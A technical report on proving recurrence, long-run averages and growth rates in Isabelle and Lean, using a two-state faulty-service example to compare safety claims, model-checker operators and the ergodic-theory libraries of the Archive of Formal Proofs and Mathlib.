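# Machine-checked ergodic theory: proving recurrence, long-run averages and growth rates in Isabelle and Lean

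## Background: systems that run for ever and proofs checked by machine

Ergodic theory studies what happens when the same rule acts on a system endlessly. Its theorems describe which states come back, what fraction of the time the system spends in each kind of state, and how fast accumulated quantities grow. The subject came out of statistical physics, where physicists wanted to replace the average of a quantity over a very long time by its average over all the states a gas could be in. For about sixty years they had no rigorous argument for doing so. *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics* traces that problem up to the theorems of George Birkhoff and John von Neumann, whose proofs appeared in 1931 and 1932.

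A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Two of them, Isabelle and Lean, now have libraries that include some ergodic theory, so someone proving a property of a system that runs indefinitely can build on theorems that a machine has already checked.

### A service with no last step

Suppose an online service is either OK or FAULTY at each step. If it is OK, it becomes FAULTY at the next step with probability 0.01, and if it is FAULTY, it becomes OK with probability 0.2. These probabilities depend only on its current state, not on its earlier ones.

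Suppose the service starts OK and somebody tries to prove it safe by showing that it does not fail. The probability that it does not fail is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, over 10 steps, about 0.37 over 100 steps, and about 0.00004 over 1,000 steps. A proof assistant could confirm each of these numbers, but a deployed system has no natural last step, so a bound over a fixed number of steps does not cover it. Extending the bound to more steps doesn't help here either, since the probability that the service never fails is zero.

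A claim about proportions has a better chance of holding for ever. Let q be the probability that the service is FAULTY at some step. At the next step that probability is 0.01(1 − q) + 0.8q, because the service either breaks or fails to recover. The probability stays the same from one step to the next exactly when

q = 0.01(1 − q) + 0.8q, which gives 0.21q = 0.01 and so q = 0.01/0.21 = 1/21.

If the service begins FAULTY with probability 1/21 (a little under 5%) and OK with probability 20/21, it has the same probabilities at every later step. Such an initial distribution is called a stationary start.

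The calculation gives a probability of 1/21 that the service is FAULTY at a single moment, taken over all the runs it might have had. An operator sees only one run, and we need an ergodic theorem to conclude that the service spends 1/21 of that run FAULTY. Stating such a theorem takes some vocabulary.

### Measures, maps and averages

Some sets of points are too irregular to have a size, so mathematicians assign sizes only to a fixed family of sets, called the measurable sets. This family must be a sigma-algebra, which means that it contains the whole space, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any sequence of its members. A probability measure μ gives every measurable set a number between 0 and 1. The whole space has measure 1, and the measure of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their measures, even for an infinite sequence of sets. On a circle of circumference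 1, the measure of an arc can be its length. On the space of infinite sequences of fair coin tosses, the set of sequences that begin with three heads has measure 1/8.

A property holds for almost every point if the exceptions form a set of measure zero. The sequence that shows heads for ever is a point of the coin-toss space, but its measure is at most 1/2^n for every n and is therefore zero. The service also has a run in which it breaks and never recovers. The probability of staying FAULTY for n steps in a row is 0.8^n, which tends to zero as n grows, so a theorem about almost every run need not hold for that run.

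Let T be a map that sends each point of the space to the next one. T is measure-preserving if μ(T⁻¹A) = μ(A) for every measurable A, where T⁻¹A is the set of points that T sends into A. Rotating a circle by a fixed angle is measure-preserving, since arcs keep their length. For coin tosses, the corresponding map is the shift, which drops the first toss and moves all the others up one place. If A is the set of sequences whose first toss is heads, then T⁻¹A is the set whose second toss is heads, and both sets have measure 1/2. Using T⁻¹A rather than the image T(A) in the definition matters, because a measure-preserving map can change the measure of an image. The shift maps the sequences that start with heads, which have measure 1/2, onto the entire space, which has measure 1.

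A map with no randomness in it can describe coin tossing. The lecture notes *Ergodicity* explain that if a single point stands for a whole infinite sample path, the evolution in time becomes completely deterministic, and all the chance is in the choice of the starting point. For the service, a point is likewise one infinite run of OKs and FAULTYs, and the shift drops its first step. The shift preserves the measure with the stationary start, but not if the service certainly starts OK, because FAULTY then has probability 0 at the first step and 0.01 at the second.

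The orbit of a point x is the sequence x, Tx, T^2 x, and so on. Given a quantity f that takes a numerical value at each point, the Birkhoff sum adds up its values along the first n points of the orbit:

S_n f(x) = f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(T^(n−1) x).

Dividing S_n f by n gives the time average. The space average is the integral of f with respect to μ, which does not involve T. For the coin tosses, let f be 1 if the first toss is heads and 0 otherwise. Then S_n f counts the heads among the first n tosses, the time average is the observed frequency of heads, and the space average is 1/2. For the service, let f be 1 if the run begins in FAULTY and 0 otherwise. Then the time average is the fraction of the first n steps on which the run was FAULTY, and the space average under the stationary start is 1/21.

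Time averages and space averages can disagree even when both exist. When the circle rotates by a quarter turn, the orbit of 0 cycles through 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so it is in the arc from 0 to 1/8 a quarter of the time. The orbit of 0.2 cycles through 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95 and never enters the arc. The space average is the measure of the arc, 1/8, and no point of the circle has 1/8 as its time average.

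The cause is an invariant set. A set A is invariant if T⁻¹A = A, so that an orbit never enters or leaves A. The arc from 0 to 1/8 together with its three quarter-turn copies is invariant under the rotation and has measure 1/2, so only half of the circle can reach the target. The invariant sets form a sigma-algebra, called the invariant sigma-algebra. A measure-preserving map T is ergodic if every invariant set has measure zero or full measure, which rules out any such split. Rotation by an irrational fraction of a full turn and the coin-toss shift are both ergodic. The shift on runs of the service is also ergodic, because the service can get from each of its states to the other.

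An ordinary-looking system can fail to be ergodic. Suppose a fair coin toss at installation permanently decides whether the service recovers with probability 0.2 or 0.04. The second kind of installation has a stationary probability of 0.01/0.05 = 1/5 for FAULTY. Averaged over both kinds, the probability is about 0.124 at every step, which is a correct space average. But no single installation has this average in the long run, because half of them are FAULTY about 5% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A customer who relied on 0.124 for a particular installation would have a one in two chance of finding it FAULTY more often than expected.

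### Four theorems

Henri Poincaré showed that if T preserves a finite measure and A has positive measure, then almost every point of A returns to A infinitely often. The theorem does not require T to be ergodic. It gives no information about how long a return takes or how frequent the returns are, a question that Shapiro (2018) uses to introduce time averages in *The Birkhoff & Maximal Ergodic Theorems*.

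Birkhoff showed in 1931 that for a map that preserves a probability measure and an integrable function f, the time averages of f converge for almost every starting point, and that the limit is the space average if the map is ergodic. For the coin tosses, this is the law of large numbers. For the service, the theorem implies that with a stationary start, almost every run spends 1/21 of its time FAULTY in the long run, which the earlier calculation could not establish. Without ergodicity the limit still exists but may differ between starting points, as it does for the quarter turn of the circle. In general, the limit is the conditional expectation of f given the invariant sigma-algebra, which is roughly the average of f over the part of the space that the orbit cannot leave.

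Sixteen years later, Kac (1947) proved in *On the Notion of Recurrence in Discrete Stochastic Processes* how long Poincaré's returns take on average. If the map is ergodic, a point of A takes 1/μ(A) steps on average to return to A for the first time. For the set of runs that begin in FAULTY, this gives 21 steps, which one can check by hand. A FAULTY service is still FAULTY after one step with probability 0.8. Otherwise it becomes OK and takes another 100 steps on average to break, so the mean is 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21. Staying FAULTY counts as a return after one step, so 21 is not the average gap between separate outages.

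The fourth theorem, which John Kingman proved in 1968, covers subadditive quantities. If functions u(n, x) satisfy u(n+m, x) ≤ u(n, x) + u(m, T^n x), together with an integrability condition, then u(n, x)/n converges for almost every x, possibly to minus infinity. Such a family is called a subadditive cocycle, and the limit is its growth rate. For example, u(n, x) can be the logarithm of the norm of a product of n matrices, where the orbit of x determines which matrix comes next. The inequality then holds because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. If the inequality is always an equality, u is a Birkhoff sum and Kingman's theorem reduces to Birkhoff's. *Effective Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems for Banach Space Cocycles* (2026) starts from Kingman's theorem and derives a version that controls the growth along a whole orbit.

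### What a proof assistant checks

In an ordinary paper, an author who needs one of these theorems cites it. *A Direct Route to Markov Chain Convergence via Asymptotic Equivalence* (2026), for example, cites Birkhoff's theorem as the only result it uses without proof. In a proof assistant, this works only if somebody has already stated and proved the theorem in the same system. The user can then refer to the theorem by name, but must prove each of its hypotheses, such as that the map preserves the measure and that the function is integrable.

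The user of a proof assistant writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against fixed rules of logic. The rest of the software can be large and even buggy. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* that nobody has to trust the automation that helps to build a proof, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it. The kernel checks proofs written by AI in the same way.

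Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, notes that the kernel establishes only that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, and that a human must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. For example, Avigad and colleagues point out that if the system defines multiplication wrongly, a proof that x times y equals y times x shows nothing about multiplication. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds a case that is harder to spot, in which no object can meet the hypotheses, so the theorem is vacuously true.

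In ergodic theory, a wrong definition can make any statement about "almost every run" provable. Suppose a mistake in the definition of the measure on runs gives every set of runs measure zero. Every set of exceptions then has measure zero too, so the kernel will accept correct proofs both that "almost every run spends 1/21 of its time FAULTY" and that "almost every run is never FAULTY".

Even a faithful statement is about a model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) distinguishes confidence in the derivation, which the kernel has checked, from confidence in the assumptions needed to apply the result to a deployed system. For the service, those assumptions include the figures 0.01 and 0.2 and the premise that they never change. A new release could change them, and no kernel can check whether it will.

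Isabelle is the older of the two systems. Eberl, in *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, dates it to 1986 and notes that it supports several logics, although nearly everyone uses higher-order logic, which gives Isabelle/HOL its name. Higher-order logic is simpler and less expressive than Lean's logic, but Isabelle/HOL has good automation and a large library of analysis. The Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) collects developments that users have written in Isabelle. It is refereed like a scientific journal, but its maintainers also keep testing accepted entries against the current version of Isabelle. The Isabelle library relevant to this report is the AFP entry *Ergodic Theory* by Gouezel (2015).

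Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its logic is a dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value. Avigad and colleagues describe this logic as slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Lean itself contains very little mathematics. The real numbers, measures and integrals come from Mathlib, a library that a large community maintains. Mathlib gained ergodic theory later than Isabelle did, and its file on measure-preserving maps lists the Isabelle development as a partial source.

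In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for all or part of a missing proof. Lean accepts the statement anyway and compiles the file with a warning, so even `theorem bad : 1 = 2 := by sorry` goes through. Authors legitimately use `sorry` to outline a long proof and fill in the gaps later. But a theorem that relies on `bad` need not contain the word `sorry` itself, and according to Lean's reference manual the editor still puts blue check marks next to such a theorem. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists everything the theorem assumes without proof, directly or through other results. If the theorem or anything it relies on uses `sorry`, the list contains the entry `sorryAx`.

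## Choosing which long-run claim to prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If the system runs forever, the argument's main claim can take at least six forms, and each needs a different kind of theorem. In the table, x_k is the state at step k of a run, B is the set of bad states, A is a set of good states, and 1_B(x) is 1 if x is in B and 0 otherwise. The last column gives each claim in the notation of PRISM, a program that checks properties of probabilistic models, following PRISM's *Property Specification*.

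| Claim | In symbols | What usually proves it | In PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad state never occurs | x_k ∉ B for all k | An inductive invariant | `P>=1 [ G !"bad" ]` |
| The bad state occurs only finitely often | For some N, x_k ∉ B for all k ≥ N | The Borel–Cantelli lemma | `P>=1 [ F G !"bad" ]` |
| A good state recurs for ever | For every N, x_k ∈ A for some k ≥ N | Poincaré's recurrence theorem | `P>=1 [ G F "good" ]` |
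| The fraction of time in the bad state tends to p | (1/n) Σ_{k<n} 1_B(x_k) → p | Birkhoff's theorem | `S<=0.05 [ "bad" ]` |
| An error grows or shrinks at rate λ | u(n, x)/n → λ | Kingman's theorem | No operator |
| Failure within N steps is unlikely | P(x_k ∈ B for some k ≤ N) ≤ ε | A union bound or a concentration inequality | `P<=0.01 [ F<=N "bad" ]` |

In PRISM's notation, G means "always", F means "eventually", and P>=1 means "with probability 1". The operator S gives a long-run probability.

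For the first five claims, the author must also choose whether to prove the claim for every run or for almost every run. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) uses "surely" when all outcomes satisfy the claim, as if an adversary picked them, and "almost surely" when the outcomes that satisfy it have probability 1. The online service of the previous section returns to OK almost surely but not surely, because in one possible run it breaks and never recovers.

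### What each claim leaves open

To prove that a bad state never occurs, one looks for an inductive invariant: a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no bad state, and has no step leading out of it. This condition is weaker than invariance in ergodic theory because it allows a run to enter the set from outside. The proof needs no probabilities and covers every run. But it doesn't show that the system does anything useful, since a service that is switched off also never gives a wrong answer. And in many real systems, including the example service, a bad state can occur, so no such proof exists.

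Proving that a service fails "only finitely often" puts no limit on how many times it fails. Suppose that developers keep fixing bugs, so that the service fails at step k with probability 1/k², independently of the other steps. These probabilities add up to about 1.64, and because the sum is finite, almost every run has finitely many failures by the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probability is 1/k instead, the sum is infinite, and because the steps are independent, almost every run fails infinitely often, even though the mean number of failures in the first million steps is only about 14.

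The recurrence of a good state does not limit how often bad states occur. In the service, OK and FAULTY both recur forever in almost every run. Ruling out endless failures requires proving the second claim in the table for FAULTY; proving the third claim for OK is not enough.

The long-run fraction of failures can be zero even if the failures never stop. Suppose a system fails at every step whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). It fails 1,000 times in the first million steps and a million times in the first trillion. After n steps the fraction of failures is at most √n/n = 1/√n, which tends to 0. So proving that the limit is 0 does not prove that the system never fails, or even that it fails only finitely often. With a stationary start, this pattern has probability zero, because Birkhoff's theorem implies that almost every run that fails at least once fails a positive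 fraction of the time. This need not hold for a system whose behaviour drifts.

Optimising an average can also produce runs like this. In *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties*, Baier, Bertrand and colleagues (2019) describe a system that cycles through three states a, b and c and can stay in a for any number of steps. They measure how often the property "stay in a until reaching b" holds, and it fails exactly when the system is in c. Going straight round the cycle gives a frequency of 2/3. Doubling the time spent in a on each round gives a frequency of 1, the maximum, although the system still visits c on every round and therefore infinitely often. It makes 19 of these visits in the first million steps.

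An average also gives no weight to a catastrophe that lasts a single step. One bad step among n changes the time average by 1/n, and this change still tends to zero if the step is weighted a billion times more heavily. If the system instead stays in a DESTROYED state for ever, the fraction of time spent there tends to 1 on every run that reaches it, so the average does register the loss. If the model restarts the system at the next step, as modellers sometimes do to get a stationary distribution, losing a plant counts the same as one step of downtime.

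Growth rates have a different gap. Suppose that each FAULTY step of the service doubles a numerical error and each OK step cuts it by 10%. The growth rate of the error's logarithm is

(1/21) ln 2 + (20/21) ln 0.9 ≈ −0.067,

so in almost every run the error shrinks in the long run by about 6.5% per step. Yet the mean error over all runs grows by about 60% per step. A run stays FAULTY for another step with probability 0.8, and its error doubles when it does, so the contribution of such runs to the mean is multiplied by 1.6 each time. A negative growth rate is therefore compatible with rare errors that are enormous.

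Only the last claim in the table bounds what happens by a given date, but it does not cover anything after step N. Whether a run satisfies "finitely often", "recurs for ever" or a claim about the long-run average does not depend on any finite beginning. Gaba calls such claims prefix-independent. A run that satisfies one of them still satisfies it if a billion failures are added at the start.

### How model checkers state long-run averages

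Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems began to study long-run averages fairly late. In *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems*, de Alfaro (1998) argued that the specification methods of the time could not express long-run averages such as throughput, average response time and mean time between failures. He proposed adding "experiments" to a temporal logic. An experiment is a small labelled graph that describes a pattern the system repeats, such as a request followed by a grant or a rejection. The specification then bounds the average outcome or duration of the experiment.

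PRISM now has operators for long-run probabilities and averages. In its basic setting, the model is a finite Markov chain, a system with finitely many states whose next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the current one. For the service, which is such a chain, `S=? [ "faulty" ]` returns the long-run probability of being FAULTY, 1/21. If the user attaches a number called a reward (or cost) to each state, `R=? [ S ]` returns the long-run average reward. PRISM's benchmark suite includes the long-run probability that a mainframe is available and the long-run throughput of its high-priority jobs.

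Many models also leave some choices open, such as a controller's decisions, and these models are called Markov decision processes (MDPs). A policy that makes every choice using only the current state turns a finite MDP into a finite Markov chain, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model's decisions as such a policy. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, PRISM supports steady-state properties only for discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains, not for MDPs. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, has an operator LRA for long-run averages. In a model with choices, the user can ask for the minimum or maximum over all ways of making them, according to Storm's *Properties*.

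The verification literature usually calls the long-run average reward of a run its mean payoff. The definition has to cover runs whose averages never converge. For example, if a controller keeps the service OK for 1 step, FAULTY for 2, OK for 4, FAULTY for 8, and so on, the fraction of FAULTY steps keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Baier and colleagues define mean payoff by the lower limit of the averages, and Gaba defines it by the upper limit. If the payoff measures something good, the upper limit is more lenient, because a run passes as long as its average keeps returning to the threshold. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) notes that the two limits agree on almost every path in a finite Markov chain, so the difference matters only if the model contains choices or is infinite.

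The operator S can also mislead, because it returns an average over runs. For the two kinds of installation in the previous section, `S=? [ "faulty" ]` gives an average of 0.124 when evaluated from the state before the coin toss. The user can avoid this by evaluating the query separately from a state after each outcome. The problem does not arise in a finite chain where every state can reach every other.

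Long-run averages can also describe properties of the future. Baier and colleagues define the long-run probability of such a property, roughly the chance that it holds of the rest of the run after many steps, and suggest it as a refined measure of availability. For the service, the property "FAULTY now and for the next nine steps" has long-run probability (1/21) × 0.8^9, or about 0.0064. They also show that, in a finite chain where every state can reach every other, the property "a until b" has long-run probability at least q exactly when it holds at a fraction q or more of the positions of almost every run. Birkhoff's theorem gives the same link between probability and frequency for systems far more general than finite chains.

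A proof assistant's ergodic theorem mainly adds generality. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of a children's board game with about 22,500 states, and warns that the user must make sure the state space is finite. A counter with no upper limit is enough to keep the construction from terminating. Ergodic theorems also apply to a queue of unlimited length, a temperature that takes real values, or a process whose next step depends on its entire past, provided that the author finds an invariant probability measure. But Birkhoff's theorem shows only that the time average converges to an integral, which somebody still has to evaluate, whereas for a particular finite chain the model checker calculates the number 1/21, up to its numerical precision.

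### Are averages good safety criteria?

The practical reason to prove claims about averages is that engineers already use averages to certify dangerous equipment. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions that act on demand by their average probability of failure. The slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) give a range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for the strictest of its four levels. For systems in continuous operation, such as railway signalling, Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* describes the corresponding measure, an average frequency of dangerous failures. These figures are averages over demands or operating hours, not limits as time goes to infinity, but they rest on the same idea that whether a failure is acceptable depends on how often it happens.

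A designer can also divide a rate among the parts of a system. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours, assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and allows each of them one accident per billion hours. A designer can't divide up a requirement that failures never happen, and no physical component could meet it.

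One objection to using a long-run average is that it can be good despite arbitrarily long bad stretches. *Window mean payoff* addresses this. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013) replaces the average in the limit with an average that the system must reach within a bounded time. The fixed version uses a chosen length ℓ and threshold λ. It requires that, after some point, every position begins a stretch of at most ℓ steps whose average payoff is at least λ. This implies that the ordinary long-run average is also at least λ.

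The example service fails this test for every ℓ and every λ above 0. If each OK step has a payoff of 1 and each FAULTY step a payoff of 0, the long-run average is 20/21. But almost every run contains infinitely many stretches of ℓ FAULTY steps in a row, and no window of at most ℓ steps that starts at the beginning of such a stretch has a positive average. To pass the test, the service has to change. Suppose that a watchdog forces it to recover after at most three FAULTY steps. The worst possible run then alternates three FAULTY steps with one OK step, so every position has a window of at most four steps with an average of at least 1/4. The long-run average also rises, to about 97.6%. A safety case could well state both the window bound and the long-run average, since they measure different things. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*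 (2025) studies how to choose a policy with the best expected window payoff among those that keep a worst-case guarantee. The window condition still ignores a finite beginning of each run, so it does not protect the first users of a system.

Another objection is that an average can hide who bears the risk. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a rule proposed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes the average risk on a typical flight of all airplanes of a model from the specific risk on a given flight where a particular condition exists. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a thrust-reverser valve. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. The average risk over all 767 flights poorly described the danger on that one, much as 0.124 poorly describes either kind of installation.

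The FAA responded by keeping its criteria for average risk and adding to them. Its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay undetected for more than one flight. It also requires them to list the maintenance tasks that their safety assessments identify as necessary. I take this as good evidence against relying on an average alone, but little evidence against using one.

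A long-run average ignores any finite beginning. Irreversible harm is the hardest case for it, because a loss that happens once disappears in the limit. PRISM's total reward `R=? [ C ]` instead adds up failures, giving the expected number over the whole endless run. A single catastrophe then counts in full, but for the example service the total is infinite. PRISM can also discount, multiplying the reward at step i by d^i for some factor d below 1. This makes the total finite but gives little weight to the distant future. With d = 0.9, a catastrophe at step 100 counts for less than 0.00003 of one at the start.

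For irreparable harm, it is better to prove that the bad state never occurs, or to bound its probability over the system's working life. The FAA's strictest category takes the second approach. Its 2022 proposal defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one not anticipated during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. A rate of one per billion flight hours fits that definition only because fleets retire. At that rate, the expected number of occurrences over 100 million flight hours is 0.1, but an endless run would have infinitely many.

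## Choosing a library: what Isabelle and Mathlib contain

Three of the claims in the previous section need theorems from ergodic theory: Poincaré's for recurrence, Birkhoff's for long-run averages, and Kingman's for growth rates. Isabelle has had all three for years. Mathlib has Poincaré's, and the best available evidence suggests it has had Birkhoff's since 2026, but there is no sign of Kingman's. Neither Isabelle nor Lean can load the other's proofs, so the choice of library also determines where to build the model.

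### The Isabelle library

Gouezel published the AFP entry on December 1, 2015, with contributions from Eberl, and it has grown since. The full document, Gouezel's *Ergodic theory in Isabelle*, has a chapter on Kingman's theorem, which the abstract on the entry's web page does not mention. The document runs to almost a hundred pages of definitions, statements and comments, even without the proofs.

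The files build on one another. Gouezel starts with about thirteen pages of general lemmas that Isabelle's standard library lacked, and remarks that some of them would ideally move there. One lemma, a step towards Egorov's theorem, concerns properties that hold from some step onward at almost every point. For any ε > 0, it shows that there is a single step N from which the property holds at all points outside a set of measure less than ε, but it does not give the value of N.

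The next two files are about ordinary sequences. The first proves Fekete's lemma: if u(m+n) ≤ u(m) + u(n) for all m and n, then u(n)/n converges to its greatest lower bound, which may be minus infinity. This is the special case of Kingman's theorem where the sequence does not depend on a starting point.

The second file concerns densities. The upper density of a set of times is the upper limit of the fraction of the first n steps that belong to it, and the lower density is the lower limit. In the previous section's example of a controller that makes each OK or FAULTY period twice as long as the last, the FAULTY times have upper density 2/3 and lower density 1/3. Gouezel proves that if the average of a non-negative error tends to 0, the error itself tends to 0 along a set of times of density 1. The converse requires the error to be bounded. Suppose the error is k at every step k that is a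 perfect square, and 0 at all others. It is 0 on a set of times of density 1, yet its average over the first n steps is about √n/3, which grows without limit.

After these preliminaries, Gouezel works inside locales. A locale in Isabelle is a named set of assumptions, here about a measure M and a map T. Once a user has proved the assumptions for a particular M and T, every theorem in the locale applies to them.

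| Locale | What the user must prove |
|---|---|
| `qmpt` | M is sigma-finite, and T⁻¹A has measure zero exactly when A does |
| `mpt` | As for `qmpt`, and T⁻¹A always has the same measure as A |
| `fmpt` | As for `mpt`, and the whole space has finite measure |
| `pmpt` | As for `fmpt`, and the whole space has measure 1 |
| `conservative` | As for `qmpt`, and every A of positive measure overlaps T⁻ⁿA in a set of positive measure for some n > 0 |
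| `ergodic_pmpt` | As for `pmpt`, and every invariant set has measure zero or full measure |

A measure is sigma-finite if countably many sets of finite measure cover the space, as unit intervals cover the real line. The first two locales therefore allow the whole space to have infinite measure. Recurrence can then fail. For example, adding 1 to every integer preserves the number of integers in a set, but no integer returns to its starting point.

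For the service, M is the distribution on runs with a stationary start and T is the shift. To apply the lemma `pmpt_I`, the user has to prove that M is a probability measure, that T is measurable, and that T⁻¹A has the same measure as A for every measurable A. The user can then also use everything in `qmpt`, `mpt` and `fmpt`. Recurrence follows without further proof, because Gouezel states Poincaré's theorem as an inclusion between locales, under which every `fmpt` is conservative.

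The user has to prove ergodicity separately. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Ergodicity* has ergodic versions of all these locales. It also contains a lemma showing that if T is ergodic and A differs from T⁻¹A only by a set of measure zero, then A has measure zero or full measure, so the user doesn't have to prove that A is exactly invariant.

The file that defines `qmpt`, `mpt`, `fmpt` and `pmpt` also treats factors. A factor of a system is a simpler system obtained by discarding part of the state. Suppose a monitor records one measurable quantity f at each step of a finite measure-preserving system. Gouezel proves that the infinite logs f(x), f(Tx), f(T²x), … form a factor, with the shift as its map. An author can then prove a theorem about the logs and carry it back to the full system. A related construction, the natural extension, turns a map that has no inverse into one that does.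 It requires the space to be Polish, as the real line and the space of coin tosses are, a restriction Gouezel calls "almost completely satisfactory".

In Isabelle, each measure has its own underlying space, which can be smaller than the type its points belong to. Gouezel therefore writes many preimages with a special symbol, two dashes and a backquote, that may puzzle newcomers. It keeps only the points inside that space. Mathlib's measures are defined on a whole type, so Mathlib users don't meet this complication.

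After Poincaré's theorem, the recurrence file covers first return times and Kac's theorem. In *Theory Invariants*, Gouezel defines the invariant sigma-algebra and proves Birkhoff's theorem without assuming ergodicity, so the limit is a conditional expectation. The ergodicity file restates Kac's and Birkhoff's theorems for ergodic maps, where both take a simpler form. The simpler form will suit most safety arguments, but an argument about the two kinds of installation from the first section would need the general one, because no single long-run average applies to both kinds.

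A short file on the shift for an infinite product measure covers coin tosses and other independent repetitions, but not the service, whose next state depends on its current one. Eberl's proof of the strong law of large numbers, listed in TUM's *Past Formalisation Projects*, builds on this part of the library. The law follows quickly from Birkhoff's theorem. Kingman's theorem comes next, with versions for almost-everywhere convergence, convergence of integrals, ergodic maps and invertible maps.

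The last four files show why Gouezel, who does research in ergodic theory, wrote the library. They contain complete proofs of the main theorems of two research papers. In the first, from 2015, Gouezel and Karlsson refined Kingman's theorem and used it to study random products of maps that never increase distances. A file on a theorem by Kohlberg and Neyman uses similar ideas to study a single such map applied repeatedly.

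The second paper, from 2018, concerns normalizing sequences, the numbers B_n for which S_n f/B_n has a limiting distribution. For coin tosses scored +1 and −1, √n is such a sequence. Gouezel proves that normalizing sequences cannot grow exponentially in a conservative system, and that they grow at most polynomially if the map preserves a probability measure. The file on transfer operators, which describe how a map moves densities, contains preliminary results for this proof.

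Because of this purpose, the library is very general, but it offers little help with engineering models. Its examples of measure-preserving maps are translations of Euclidean space, skew products (in which one system drives another) and maps on some trivial spaces of measure zero. A user reasoning about a Markov chain must first connect the chain to the locales.

### Mathlib

Mathlib's definitions resemble Isabelle's, partly because Mathlib's *Measure preserving maps* draws on the Isabelle formalization. In Lean, `MeasurePreserving f μ ν` means that f is measurable and carries the measure μ to ν. The two measures may be on different spaces, and a dynamical system is the case where they are the same. Mathlib has no locales, so the user gives a theorem a proof of `MeasurePreserving T μ μ` as an argument. Lean usually infers automatically that μ is a probability measure.

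Similar names can have different definitions in the two libraries, so a user who moves between them should compare definitions. For a map T to be quasi-measure-preserving, Isabelle requires that the preimage T⁻¹A of a measurable set A have measure zero exactly when A does. Mathlib requires only that T⁻¹A have measure zero whenever A does. The map that halves every number in the interval from 0 to 1 meets Mathlib's condition but not Isabelle's. The upper half of the interval has measure 1/2, but its preimage is empty because the map sends no number there.

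The definitions of a conservative map differ too. Isabelle's locale requires a set of returning points with positive measure, while Mathlib's definition requires only one returning point. This difference doesn't matter, because Gouezel proves in the lemma `conservativeI2` that the weaker condition is enough if it holds for every set of positive measure. Mathlib also contains a proof of Poincaré's theorem for conservative maps, and therefore for maps that preserve a finite measure.

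In October 2022, almost seven years after the AFP entry appeared, Nash (2022), in *Ergodic maps / measures*, asked other Lean users whether Mathlib had a definition of ergodic maps, found none, and proposed one. Mathlib's *Ergodic maps and measures* now defines three related notions. A map is pre-ergodic if every measurable set with f⁻¹(s) = s has measure zero or full measure, whether or not the map preserves the measure. An ergodic map is pre-ergodic and preserves the measure. A quasi-ergodic map is pre-ergodic but need only be quasi-measure-preserving.

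The first ergodic theorem in Mathlib was von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem. Kudryashov (2023), in *time averages for ergodic theorems?*, had proved it for isometric linear operators on a Hilbert space, but thought that neither the statement nor the proof looked right, and proposed a general definition of time averages. Every such definition must specify the average over zero steps, a question that came up in the discussion. Mathlib's `birkhoffAverage` is 0 in that case because Lean defines the inverse of 0 as 0.

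Von Neumann's theorem implies that for large n, all but a small proportion of runs have time averages close to the limit. But the exceptional runs may differ at each n, so the theorem does not rule out that every run's average strays from the limit infinitely often. A safety case that depends on a single run's average eventually staying close to the limit therefore needs Birkhoff's theorem.

Mathlib also has some results that Gouezel's entry does not include. Mathlib's *Radon-Nikodym derivative of invariant measures* shows that if a map preserves two finite measures, it also preserves the density of one with respect to the other. This helps to identify a limit. An invariant density is constant under an ergodic map, so an invariant probability measure that has a density with respect to the ergodic probability measure must equal it. In other areas Mathlib was still incomplete in late 2025.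 Oettl (2025) wanted to formalize weak mixing, a property stronger than ergodicity, and first had to define factors of measure-preserving systems.

### How Birkhoff's theorem came to Lean

Work on the pointwise theorem started at a workshop on machine-checked mathematics at the Lorentz Center on July 10–14, 2023. According to Reservoir's *Birkhoff's ergodic theorem in Lean 4*, Marcello Seri, Marco Lenci and Guillaume Dubach took part in the project and Gouezel supervised it. (Reservoir is Lean's index of packages.)

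That September, Kudryashov (2023) asked in *Birkhoff ergodic theorem* whether the theorem has a direct proof for vector-valued functions. The only proofs Gouezel knew start with real-valued functions, because they use the ordering of the real numbers. He sketched how to extend the result to vectors. He then noticed that Mathlib lacked even the strong law of large numbers for vectors, and added it using a simpler form of the same argument.

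In June 2024, Reis (2024) announced a complete proof for real-valued functions in *Birkhoff Ergodic Theorem* and asked how to get it into Mathlib. Gouezel replied that Mathlib already had the invariant sigma-algebra that Reis had defined afresh, and that the supporting lemmas should be more general. Reis had also assumed that the function is both integrable and measurable, but Gouezel thought integrability should be enough. In Mathlib, an integrable function need not be measurable, only equal almost everywhere to a measurable function.

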